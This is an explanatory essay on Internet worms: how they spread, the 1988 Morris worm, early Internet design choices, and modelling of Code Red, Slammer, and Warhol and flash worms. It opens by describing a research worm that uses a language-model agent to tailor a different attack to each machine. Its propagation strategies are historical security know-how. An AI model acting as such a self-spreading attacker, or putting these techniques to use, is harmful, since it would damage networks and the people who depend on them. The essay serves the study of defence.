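# Internet worms and the defence of the Internet against attackers smarter than the defender

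## What a worm is and what stopping one requires

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network and runs on each new machine without human help. The first widely known worm disrupted the Internet in November 1988. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Defenders have always caught up with such outbreaks, largely because a worm could do only what its author had written into it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) described a laboratory worm that overcame this limit by using a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. How much of the old defence would still work against such attackers is an open question, and it is hard to think about without knowing what a worm does and why the old defence worked.

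### Worms, viruses and botnets

A virus also copies itself, but it does so by inserting its code into other programs or files, and it often needs a person to open one of them. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in the US government handbook *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, say that a worm, by contrast, is self-contained and usually starts itself. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* that the distinction is blurry in practice, and they include email worms such as Melissa, which needed someone to open an attachment. A strict definition would exclude these. That definition is useful because it separates programs that can spread only as fast as people read their mail from programs without that limit.

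A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one operator controls over the network. A worm is one way to build a botnet, but there are others, and many worms never build one. Botnets are relevant to worms mainly because the operator's channel to the machines lets a worm's author send new instructions after release.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same front-door lock to a million homes, and any key opens it if you lift the handle while turning. This defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something that should be forbidden. Lifting the handle while turning the key is the exploit, the method that takes advantage of the flaw. When the manufacturer learns of the problem, it sends every customer a replacement part, which is the patch. If burglars were using the trick before the part existed, the flaw was a zero-day. A household's patch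 gap is the time between the part's release and the day the household installs it, and some households never do.

Software suits worms so well because one flaw in a popular program can leave millions of machines open to the same method, and a worm, unlike a burglar, does not have to walk to each of the million doors.

"Flaw" covers more than programming mistakes. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions, and several of those for *vulnerability* include weak procedures and controls, so a factory password that nobody changed can count. "Zero-day" has two meanings. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* requires only that the flaw be previously unknown, while in Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* the term depends on whether a patch exists. A flaw that is public knowledge while the vendor is still working on the fix is therefore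 a zero-day only in the second sense. For a worm, the lack of a fix is what matters, because knowing about a flaw does not remove it.

Many machines stay vulnerable long after a patch is available. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* that during the Code Red outbreak of 2001, most affected machines took sixteen days to eliminate the flaw, and thousands still had it six weeks later, even though the worm was front-page news. WannaCry exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Attackers can reuse existing code when a new flaw is published. Weaver and colleagues cite Slapper, whose author added a new exploit to an earlier worm's code, and conclude that the delay between publication and a working worm can be close to zero.

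### The four steps

Every worm repeats a cycle: find a target, get in, copy itself, start the copy. The copy then does the same.

A worm can find targets simply by trying network addresses at random. This works, but it is conspicuous because ordinary computers do not contact thousands of unfamiliar machines. An attacker can instead prepare a list of victims in advance, or have the worm query a public directory of servers or read the addresses stored on each machine it takes over. That last method produces traffic that looks almost normal, since the infected machine had already communicated with those victims. Some worms do not search at all and attack any machine that contacts them.

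To get in, the worm uses an exploit, or a guessed or stolen password. Copying may happen in the same act, when the code travels along with the exploit. Or it may take a further connection: Blaster, a worm of 2003, used its exploit to make the victim connect back to the attacking machine and download the rest. (For defenders, that extra connection is one more thing to block.)

How a worm starts its new copy running affects how fast it spreads. A worm that breaks into a service which is always running, such as a web server, can start at once. One that can only leave a file on the disk has to wait until somebody logs in or restarts the machine. Weaver and colleagues also describe a route through scheduled processes, especially the programs that fetch software updates automatically. These programs are the main tool for closing security holes, but early versions did not check where an update came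 from, so an attacker who could serve the file could infect the machine.

Blocking any one step breaks the cycle, and a defence against one method of finding targets can stop a whole family of worms that depend on that method. Worm writers can respond by combining methods. In 2001, Nimda spread in several ways, so blocking one left the others open.

### Keeping an outbreak small

Defenders rarely stop every infection, but an outbreak still dies out if each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other. The number it infects is the product of how often it contacts other machines, what share of those are vulnerable, and how long it stays infected before somebody cleans it or cuts it off. If a machine stays infected for ten hours and reaches a new vulnerable machine every two hours, it infects five others, each of those infects five more, and the outbreak grows rapidly. Halving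 the share of vulnerable machines lowers the figure to two and a half, so the outbreak still grows. Also halving the contact rate and the time to removal lowers it to about 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. Containment means keeping an outbreak small by reducing any of the three factors.

Automatic updates reduce the number of vulnerable machines. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of newly reported flaws, lists doing this as quickly as possible among the goals of any response. Updates are the most thorough remedy, since a machine without the flaw is immune to every worm that exploits that flaw. But they are slow in a crisis, because somebody has to understand the flaw, write a fix and test it, which takes days even when installation is automatic.

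A firewall slows contact between a worm and its targets by letting traffic pass between two networks only if it satisfies certain rules. The Belfer Center's *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* compares it to the wall of a medieval town, with the gates as the weak point. Code Red came in through a gate, attacking web servers by the same route that ordinary visitors used, so an administrator who blocked that route kept out visitors as well as the worm. A firewall could also protect everybody else by stopping an infected server from opening web connections to the outside.

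For years, many organisations had a strong outer boundary around their networks but allowed almost free movement inside, so the boundary did nothing to stop a worm that had already got in. Segmentation divides the network so that one compromised machine can reach few others. This slows the rate at which a worm reaches machines it can infect, whatever flaw it exploits. Segmentation is also inconvenient and requires a complicated set of rules for who may reach what. The Belfer Center paper rightly points out that those rules can contain mistakes.

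Slowing contact between computers does not always stop an outbreak. Moore and colleagues discuss a scheme in which every computer limits how fast it opens connections to machines it has not contacted before. If everyone adopted it, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential, so defenders would only gain time.

The remaining option is to remove worms faster. Antivirus software can delete a worm from an infected machine, and a network operator can disconnect the machine. In *Internet Quarantines*, Schneier (2010) discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft for Internet providers to routinely isolate infected customers, clean and update their computers, and then reconnect them. The updating matters as much as the cleaning, because a machine that comes back with the same flaw will catch the same worm again. Speed is the difficulty here as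 well. Moore and colleagues found no sign in the Code Red data that human administrators could routinely step in within 24 hours, and a fast worm has finished spreading by then.

They therefore put the most hope in blocking traffic, out of the three methods. A filter only has to recognise the worm, and machines can do that without waiting for somebody to understand the flaw, which a patch requires.

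### Why one captured copy was enough

Defenders can recognise a traditional worm because its copies are much alike. Its author chooses the exploits before release. Guan and colleagues call these a fixed repertoire, and they observe that patching the flaws on that finite list has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. A larger repertoire makes more work for defenders but doesn't change their method. They capture one copy, run it on an isolated machine, and see which flaws it exploits and how it picks its targets. What they learn applies to the other copies too, so they can write a signature, a pattern of data that identifies the worm in network traffic or on a disk.

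A simulation by Moore and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much this predictability helps defenders. They modelled a worm on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, and compared two defences under ideal conditions, in which every machine took part and received each warning at the same moment. To hold the outbreak to one per cent of the vulnerable machines over a day, defenders who blocked infected machines individually, by address, had to react to each infection in under 20 minutes. Defenders who blocked anything carrying the worm's signature had about two hours, roughly six times as long, because the first infection supplied all the information needed to stop the rest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if a worm kept changing its form, defenders might need a new signature for every infected machine and would then lose this advantage.

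Attackers began to make small changes to their programs that altered the signature but not the function. When antivirus products started running suspicious files in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they could do no harm, attackers wrote malware that did nothing until it was outside the sandbox. By 2013 Souppaya and Scarfone were describing toolkits that let unskilled attackers customise their malware, in some cases for a single victim, and they thought it unsurprising that signature-based products could not keep up. But people still did the tailoring, for one victim or small group at a time. An expert team could fit an attack to a particular company at great expense, and a worm could reach everybody with little effort by reusing the same few tricks. Nobody could tailor an attack to each victim and still reach everybody, which gave defenders a good deal of protection.

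### Discovery, adaptation and anticipation

"Smarter than the defender" is too vague to be much use in describing an attacker, because it covers at least three abilities, each of which damages a different part of the defence.

Discovery is the ability to find vulnerabilities that defenders do not know about. It defeats patching because no patch exists, but many other defences still work. A worm whose only advantage is a zero-day still sends the same code to every machine, so a signature stops it once someone has caught a copy, and barriers inside the network limit its spread from the start.

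Adaptation is the ability to devise a different attack for each machine while spreading. It doesn't require a zero-day, because most networks contain old flaws, reused passwords and careless settings, and an adaptive worm can exploit whichever of these it finds on each machine. Defenders can therefore no longer infer from one copy of the worm how all the others will attack, and patching the flaw that let it into the first machine may do nothing for the second. Segmentation keeps much of its value, since even a well-chosen attack has to reach its target.

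Anticipation is the ability to foresee the defenders' response and prepare for it. Malware that lies idle in a sandbox is a small example. Anticipation mostly affects removal and the emergency measures people take during an outbreak, which work best when the attacker has not planned for them.

None of these has to be in the worm itself. A human author can supply them before release and leave the worm only to carry out the plan, as happened with Stuxnet. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose systems had no connection to the outside world. Its authors gave it four zero-days. They also expected the plant's staff to watch their instruments, so they made the worm report normal operation to the monitoring software while the centrifuges malfunctioned.

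An author can also add to a worm after releasing it. Szor's textbook chapter on the structure of worms lists remote control and an update interface among their optional parts. The author can use these to send the worm a new exploit or a response to a recent defence. But the author has to notice the problem, write the update and get it to the worm's copies. If the update comes from one central site, defenders can try to take that site down.

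The remaining possibility is that the software itself uses these abilities as it spreads. It then doesn't have to wait for its author to update it, and defenders have no update channel to cut. Until recently this was mostly speculation, because no program could examine an unfamiliar machine, form a plan and revise it when it failed.

AI agents changed that. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can plan and act towards a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and it can matter as much as the model. Guan and colleagues argue that a good harness makes up for much of what a small model lacks by supplying technical facts when the model needs them. Their worm ran on an open-weight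 model, whose parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The maker of a commercial model can refuse an attacker's requests or close the account, but nobody can do either when a worm runs its own copy of an open-weight model on a stolen machine.

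## How the early Internet neglected security, and the worm of 1988

Firewalls, automatic updates and the other defences described so far all came later than the Internet. Its designers thought about security a fair amount, although people often explain the delay by saying they never imagined anyone would abuse the network. They ranked other things above security and left most of it to the computers at the network's edges. Many of those computers were poorly protected, and in November 1988 a graduate student's worm got into thousands of them.

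### What the designers put first

The Internet began as a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA wanted to connect two networks it already had, the ARPANET and an experimental radio network, so that people on the radio network could use the large computers on the ARPANET. In 1973 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn worked out a way to do this, which became TCP/IP, the common rules that computers on different networks use to exchange data.

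David Clark, who took charge of the architecture in 1981, later wrote down what he and his colleagues had been trying to achieve. Connecting existing networks came before everything else. Below that, Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed seven goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues even when networks or gateways fail.
2. The Internet supports several types of communication service.
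3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark insisted that a different order of priorities would have produced an entirely different network. Survivability came first because a military network has to keep working while an enemy destroys parts of it. Accountability came last because in wartime people care more about using whatever equipment they have than about accounting for its use in detail. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have put accountability near the top.

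Protection against hostile users appears nowhere on the list. Clark does mention a hostile environment, but the danger he has in mind is the loss of equipment, and a network that finds its way around a destroyed gateway will deliver an attacker's data as faithfully as anyone else's. (Accountability was not a security goal in disguise either. Clark meant records of who used how much capacity, though such records might also have helped to trace an attack.)

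Survivability shaped the design more than any other goal. Suppose two computers are exchanging a long file when a gateway, one of the machines that pass data between networks, breaks down. If the gateway was keeping track of which pieces had arrived, that record is lost and the computers must start again. So the designers kept all such records in the two computers at the ends. If one of those breaks down, the exchange is over anyway, so losing the record doesn't matter. Clark calls this fate-sharing. It allowed gateways to be simple, because they could forward each packet, a small addressed block of data, without remembering anything about the exchange it belonged to.

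The designers also required only that a joining network carry packets of a reasonable size with reasonable reliability and have some form of addressing. Nobody had to check whether the sender of a packet had any business with the recipient. In practice, any machine on the Internet could try to contact any other, which a worm must do to spread.

Clark acknowledged that this design places "rather more trust" in the end machines than one in which the network does the work. By trust he meant confidence that their software worked properly, and he said little about whether their users were honest. A computer with badly written network software could harm the network as well as itself. The designers had tolerated this because at first there were few versions of the software and they could control them all. Clark reported that the problem had occasionally surfaced as the Internet grew. When his paper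 appeared in August 1988, about three months before the worm, the Internet had nearly 60,000 computers.

### Why they left encryption out

Steve Crocker, who worked on the original ARPANET, remembers the network having so few users that he and his colleagues could easily track down anyone who misused it. In SC Magazine's *Turning 30* (2019), he says they gave up security for speed. He thinks more security would have made the network harder to use and slowed its rapid growth in the 1990s.

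Cerf's regret is about public-key encryption. With older methods, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange secret messages, which is impractical among thousands of strangers. With public-key encryption, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. The same mathematics lets a computer prove its identity to another computer it has never communicated with.

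In Scientific American's 2013 interview *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf recalls that he began working on a secure Internet in 1975 with the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The equipment was classified, so he could not use it in the public version. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, but to Cerf it was still speculative mathematics. When he and his colleagues standardised the protocols in 1978, they had no practical, unclassified way to do public-key encryption. RSA, the first such method, appeared at about that time, though the interviewer admits that he has not traced the exact dates.

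Cerf had also assumed that the Defense Department would use the network only over encrypted links. According to Cloudmark's report of a talk he gave, *“Father of the Internet” wasn't thinking about attacks*, he and his colleagues planned and tested for many kinds of failure but did not plan for attacks in the same way. In hindsight, he would have put public-key encryption into the original standard.

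The method's late arrival does not fully excuse leaving it out. The ARPANET did not switch to TCP/IP until January 1983, which left five years to revise the standard if anyone had been determined to. But as Clark told SC Magazine, encryption then came in separate, expensive boxes, and because the method was built into the hardware, everyone had to agree on it beforehand. Cerf doubts that including encryption would have worked, because a network so difficult to use might never have attracted enough people.

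The NSA's role is unclear. David Reed, who took part in the early protocol design, claimed in a blog post that the agency had warned DARPA against building security into TCP/IP. This is hearsay, because he introduced the claim with "I am told", as Boing Boing's *NSA broke the Internet* (2002) shows. According to Cerf's first-hand account, the agency helped to design a secure network. Both accounts could be true if the NSA wanted such a network only for the military, but neither account establishes that.

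Clark describes a less dramatic influence that may have mattered more. The designers could get security advice from almost no one outside the NSA, whose experts thought mainly about confidentiality, where two parties who trust each other want to keep a third from listening. Most Internet traffic turned out to be between parties who were willing to communicate but did not know whether to trust each other. Worms exploit this second situation. A mail server has to accept connections from strangers, and keeping eavesdroppers out does not protect it from a stranger who means harm.

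The Internet's founders have an interest in saying that a secure network was never a realistic alternative, because leaving security out then becomes a condition of their success. But others agreed with them even after the worm. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), an official memo on the incident, reprints a statement by the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the protocols. The board promised to look for ways to make the Internet harder to disrupt, but warned that security could be extremely expensive and might do more harm than good if it obstructed the free flow of information. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility pointed out that the more secure networks of the time, in the military and in finance, sharply restricted access and offered their users less.

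This is a decent argument about encryption in 1978, but a much weaker excuse for faulty programs on the end machines, because a mail program is no harder to use if it doesn't run strangers' commands. Clark and his colleagues decided that they had no control over what application designers would do, but he concedes to SC Magazine that they underestimated how much those designers' work mattered to security.

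### Early warnings

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the firm that built the ARPANET's switching computers, wrote Creeper, a program that moved from one computer to another and displayed a message daring people to catch it. Creeper was an experiment and did not break into any computers. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then another program, Reaper, to find and delete Creeper.

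In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet local network, warned his colleagues in a memo known as RFC 602 that sites that were used to guarding the computer room door had not protected their machines against people who came in over the network. Users were choosing passwords such as their first names, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had already obtained the administrator's password on one system. A few years later Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI, ended a colonel's enthusiasm for military email by showing him how easily anyone could forge a message.

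The first programs called worms ran at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Spafford (1991) explains in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the researchers took the name from the tapeworms in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, and that they meant their worms to do useful work on many machines at once. John Shoch and Jon Hupp reported in 1982 that they had left a small worm running overnight and returned to find crashed machines all over the building. They had prepared for this, and sent out a special packet that ordered every copy to stop. Spafford points out that the author of the 1988 worm gave it no mechanism to halt its spread.

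### How the 1988 worm got in

Robert Tappan Morris was a graduate student at Cornell whose father was chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Morris released his worm from a machine at MIT to disguise its origin, according to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2022). By midnight it had reached sites including Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, the RAND Corporation and an army research laboratory.

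The worm could run on only two kinds of computer, Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines from Digital Equipment Corporation, and only if they used a version of the Unix operating system based on the one from the University of California at Berkeley. Infected machines held files and network tables listing other machines they already communicated with, and the worm found most of its targets by reading these. It then tried several ways of breaking into each target.

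One way the worm spread was through sendmail, the program that delivered email on most of these systems. Its developers had included a testing feature that let an outsider send the program commands to run in place of a recipient's address. Many manufacturers and administrators left the feature on, partly because sendmail was so complicated to set up that they needed it themselves. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that studied the worm, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that several people had told Berkeley about the flaw during one release of its software. The next release still had the feature switched on.

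The worm also got in through finger, a service that told anyone who asked whether a given user was logged in and how to reach them. The finger program stored each request in a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fitted. If a request was too long, the excess spilled into neighbouring memory and could change what the computer did next. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Morris had prepared the attack only for VAX machines, so on a Sun it just crashed the finger program. Experienced programmers already knew that the library routine behind the flaw was dangerous, and Eichin and Rochlis add that nobody should have needed it after 1979.

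The worm could also get in by guessing passwords, which didn't require a faulty program. Unix stored each password in scrambled form, in a file that every user could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses and compared the results with the file, so it could test them without failed login attempts that might leave a trace. It tried users' names, those names backwards, a list of 432 words, and finally the dictionary stored on the machine. Some sites told Spafford that this broke more than half their passwords. Since people often used the same password on several machines, one correct guess could open accounts elsewhere.

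Finally, Unix let users list other machines from which they could log in without a password. This was convenient, and people often set it up in both directions. When the worm took over a machine, it read these lists to find others likely to trust that machine, and copied itself to them as though it were the user.

Whichever of these routes it used, the worm first delivered a small program, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine. The worm could have fetched up to twenty files, but it used only three. Spafford mentions speculation that Morris had planned a more elaborate version, but nobody has settled the question.

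### Too many copies

Morris had tried to stop his worm from running too many copies on one machine. A new copy checked whether another was already running on the same computer, and if so, one of the two, picked at random, would quit. But one copy in seven skipped this check and kept running. Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on bad timing. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, most failed to detect the others and could not be made to quit later. The check for other copies also failed on slow machines, so overloaded computers accumulated even more copies. A copy that lost the draw to decide which should quit still had to finish part of its password guessing before quitting.

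Both explanations are plausible, and their effects would have added up. A computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 attempts from Cornell to infect it in under eight hours. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies on it.

The worm did nothing except spread, but it severely overloaded some of the computers it infected. Administrators measure a computer's load by counting the processes waiting to run, and on a gateway machine late at night that number was usually below ten. At the University of Utah it rose to 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. The worm destroyed no data, however, left nothing behind to do harm later, and almost never gained an administrator's privileges.

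Spafford guesses that Morris made one copy in seven immortal because he expected defenders to run a fake copy that would make the real ones quit. If so, he anticipated a plausible defence but badly misjudged the effects of preparing for it. Eichin and Rochlis consider the repeated infections critical to the worm's failure, because they slowed machines so much that people noticed and fought back. A worm that kept to one copy per machine might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

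Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 is exactly a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the Internet, so it looks more like a guess at a proportion than a count. In his 1991 report, Spafford put the share at less than 5 per cent, or under 3,000 machines. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, he later gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing "some estimates". The lower end of that range seems safer, but no one has published evidence that would settle the number.

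### Taking it apart

No organisation was responsible for dealing with such an outbreak, so the work fell to whoever was awake, mostly university staff and students. The MIT team included members of a volunteer student organisation, according to the acknowledgements of *With Microscope and Tweezers*.

The worm reached Berkeley at about ten in the evening. Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley discovered it soon afterward because a machine was unusually busy. Before midnight, the Berkeley researchers knew two of the ways it broke into computers. Just before six the next morning, less than thirteen hours after the worm was released, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail.

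Many people did not receive Bostic's message. At Purdue University, Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not read his mail. He assumed a familiar hardware fault was the cause and asked for a restart. Once he had read the message, he forwarded the warning to more than thirty other administrators, but his copy took over twelve hours to reach the University of Maryland. Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, had posted an even earlier warning at 3.34 in the morning, after Morris telephoned him. It gave three brief instructions for stopping the worm, but it sat on overloaded machines for more than a day.

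The patch also did nothing about finger. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about eight on Thursday morning, but the colleagues he wrote to did not read his message for more than twelve hours. Two people at Purdue worked it out again that evening, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. An hour later Bill Sommerfeld at MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley. Bostic then sent patches for both programs, but they arrived damaged. At 7.37 a description of the attack from the University of Rochester finally reached the mailing list where people were discussing the worm. By then administrators at Purdue had watched the worm reinfect machines that they thought they had fixed.

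Some of this delay was bad luck, and some came from how people tried to protect themselves. Many sites switched off their email when they heard that the worm travelled through sendmail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still get in through finger or a guessed password, and the sites could no longer receive instructions for removing it by email. Important machines that relayed mail for others also shut down, which delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours.

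Disconnecting completely was easier to justify, because it did protect a site that was still clean. But the site, and any others that received their mail through it, then had to wait for the cure, because the defenders depended on the same connections as the worm. Some sites were still offline more than three weeks later because their administrators did not trust the network. Spafford concluded that people needed a way to share information without using the Internet.

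Even so, the worm was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours, according to Reynolds. One captured copy was enough to study it. By Friday morning, the MIT and Berkeley groups had both translated it from machine code into something a programmer could follow. Purdue had meanwhile found a remedy that needed no patch. The worm always used the same name for one of its files, so an administrator could block infection by creating a folder with that name. A worm that could detect the failure and choose another name would have defeated this trick.

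Morris's worm had no real ability to adapt. It tried a fixed set of attacks in turn and was helpless against a machine that resisted them all. It also depended little on discovering new flaws. Some experts already knew about the sendmail flaw and the kind of mistake behind the finger flaw, though most administrators did not. Morris was rather better at anticipating the defenders. Besides creating the immortal copies, he gave the worm an ordinary program's name and had it replace its running process every few minutes to make it harder to catch. The disruption of their email hampered the defenders most, but there is no sign that he planned it.

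The MIT and Berkeley teams published descriptions of how the worm worked but kept the translated program private, because they feared that someone would make a destructive version of it before most sites had installed the patches. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected to concealing technical details, arguing that flaws get fixed when people publish them. The teams were probably right, at least in the short run, since administrators could install a patch without seeing the worm's code.

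Officials and researchers met on 8 November to review the incident. They concluded that an informal circle of Unix experts, who knew and trusted one another, had stopped the worm, and they recommended a formal crisis centre. DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University only after another break-in at the end of the month. At first, CERT was meant to serve only the ARPANET and its military counterpart.

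Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, as Hackaday notes. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He maintained that he had wanted to expose security flaws, and most people in the field now accept that he meant no harm. But he did intend the worm to spread. Spafford and others who studied the code thought he was unlikely to have released it by accident, partly because starting the program required a complicated command. Morris later became a professor at MIT.

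### Was the network to blame?

Reynolds attributes the worm to "implementation errors in two network programs", together with guessable passwords and the lists of trusted machines. All of these were faults in the end computers and the way people used them. Eichin and Rochlis likewise stress that the worm attacked particular computers and not the network itself, and neither account traces the worm to Clark's priorities.

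A more secure network might not have stopped the 1988 worm. Even if Cerf had been able to build public-key encryption into TCP/IP, the worm would have sent its attack on sendmail over an encrypted connection, and sendmail would still have run the worm's commands. Authentication would have correctly shown that the connection came from a real computer at a respectable university.

The lists of trusted machines are the best candidate for a fault in the network, because a computer recognised trusted machines by their network addresses, which attackers could often forge, and the protocols offered no better proof of identity. But the worm didn't forge addresses. It used another weakness that Eichin and Rochlis identify: the lists gave access to a whole machine at all hours, whether or not the user was there. Once the worm was running on a trusted machine, even a perfect check of the address would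 have let it through.

Putting accountability first would not have helped much either. Perfect records of every packet would have led investigators to a public machine at MIT that anonymous users could get into. John Markoff of the *New York Times* identified Morris within about two days anyway by asking people.

Still, the Internet's architecture was partly to blame. It let a worm at Cornell send a malformed request to a finger program anywhere in the country, though few of those programs needed to answer strangers. A network that blocked such contact unless someone had allowed it would have closed that route to most machines. Email would have remained open, because exchanging mail with strangers was one of the main reasons to be on the Internet. The worm never spread to the other kinds of network that had gateways to the Internet, which is some evidence that boundaries helped.

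The network's designers had made it easy for machines to contact each other, and the programmers who wrote Unix software and the people who chose weak passwords had made many machines vulnerable. Either factor alone could make a large difference to the size of the outbreak. At the University of Pennsylvania, one set of machines recorded 210 attacks in twelve hours. The network delivered them all, but they failed because none of the machines was susceptible.

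The software was also much easier to change than the network. Makers of Unix systems moved the scrambled passwords into a file that ordinary users could not read, and operating systems later acquired general protections against buffer overflows. Neither change required a new Internet, but they took a long time. The routine that had failed in the finger program stayed in the official standard for C, the language of most Unix software. By 2003, Spafford counted hundreds of buffer-overflow flaws found since the worm.

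## Code Red and Slammer: how fast worms spread

Buffer overflows like the one in the finger program were still common in 2001. On 18 June that year the security firm eEye disclosed one in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and by 13 July somebody had released Code Red, a worm that exploited it. The first version spread poorly because a programming error made all its copies try the same sequences of addresses, so new copies mostly tried addresses that older ones had already tried. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2.6 billion for recovering from Code Red and its later strains. Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, infected most of the machines vulnerable to it in about ten minutes.

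The defenders of 1988 needed two or three days, which was too slow for Code Red and far too slow for Slammer. A short calculation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases, gives the speed a defence needs.

### The equation of an outbreak

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the corrected version of Code Red. They assumed that it picked addresses at random and that infected machines stayed infected. Suppose there are N vulnerable machines and the worm has infected a share a of them. At the very start, when almost all of them are still clean, each infected machine infects K others per hour. Later, some of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so the number of new victims falls to K(1 − a) per hour. There are N·a infected machines, so in a short time dt the number of new infections is

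N·da = N·a × K(1 − a) × dt

Dividing both sides by N and dt gives

da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

The easiest way to solve this is to look at the ratio of infected to clean machines, a/(1 − a). According to the equation, this ratio grows at the constant rate K. If T is the moment when the worm has infected half the machines, the ratio equals e^(K(t − T)), and so

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

The number of infected machines follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows exponentially while few machines are infected. New infections are most frequent when half of the vulnerable machines have the worm, and then they slow because the worm keeps finding machines it has already infected.

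K is c, the number of machines an infected machine contacts per hour, multiplied by s, the share of contacted machines that are vulnerable. Code Red chose from about 4.3 billion possible addresses, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so s was roughly one in 12,000. Staniford and colleagues put K at about 1.8 per hour. To find 1.8 vulnerable machines per hour, an infected machine had to try about 21,500 addresses an hour, or about six per second.

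They estimated K from the number of attempts that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. This works because the worm chose its targets at random. Every infected machine was equally likely to try that organisation's addresses, so the number of attempts rose in proportion to the number of infected machines.

With K at 1.8 per hour, the number of infected machines at first doubles every 0.69/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes. The worm reaches half of the 360,000 machines when the ratio of infected to clean machines has risen from about 1/360,000 to 1. Starting from one machine, this takes ln(360,000)/1.8 ≈ 12.8/1.8 hours, or about seven hours. In the model, infections peak at about 2,700 machines per minute. Moore and colleagues report that the worm reached 2,000 per minute, which is reasonably close for such a simple model.

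Code Red switched itself off at midnight on 19 July, but a few machines with wrong clocks kept it alive, and it started spreading again on 1 August. This time Staniford and colleagues estimated K at only 0.7 per hour. The worm's code had not changed, so c should have been the same, and they concluded that s had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its earlier value because people had installed the patch. Patching more than half the vulnerable machines in under two weeks was a respectable achievement, but it only slowed the worm, and the number of infected machines would still have doubled about once an hour.

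The model ignores patching during the outbreak, firewalls, and differences between fast and slow machines. It also fits some worms badly. Code Red II, an unrelated worm of August 2001 that exploited the same flaw, aimed seven out of eight of its attempts at addresses near its own. Vulnerable machines often sit close together, inside one company for example, so s was much higher among those nearby addresses than on the Internet as a whole. Once such a worm gets past a company's firewall, a K measured across the whole Internet is a poor guide to how fast it will spread inside.

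Luck also affects how far a worm spreads, because one that happens to find victims quickly at the start stays ahead for the rest of the outbreak. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red a hundred times. After four hours it had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, but they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would infect no more than 80 per cent, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

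### The forecast of faster worms

In the model, Code Red takes seven hours to infect half its victims, and more than five of those hours to infect the first 10,000. If it starts with 10,000 infected machines, it infects half its victims in about two hours. Staniford and colleagues warned that an attacker could get this head start by preparing a list of likely victims before releasing the worm. The list would not have to be very accurate, and the attacker could compile it months ahead with little risk of anyone noticing.

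They tested the idea in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that tried addresses ten times as fast as a Code Red-like worm infected nearly all of them in under an hour. Giving the worm a prepared list of 10,000 machines and coordinating its copies to avoid scanning the same addresses cut this to roughly fifteen minutes. The list shortens the slow beginning of the S-curve, and the coordination shortens the slow end. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame.

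If the attacker has a longer list, covering nearly every web server on the Internet, the worm no longer has to search at random, and s becomes the share of those servers that have the flaw. Staniford and colleagues put that share at 26 per cent for a zero-day in IIS, compared with one in 12,000 for Code Red's random guesses. The worm's speed then depends mainly on how quickly machines can send copies to one another. The team called this a flash worm and estimated that it could infect almost all vulnerable servers in under thirty seconds.

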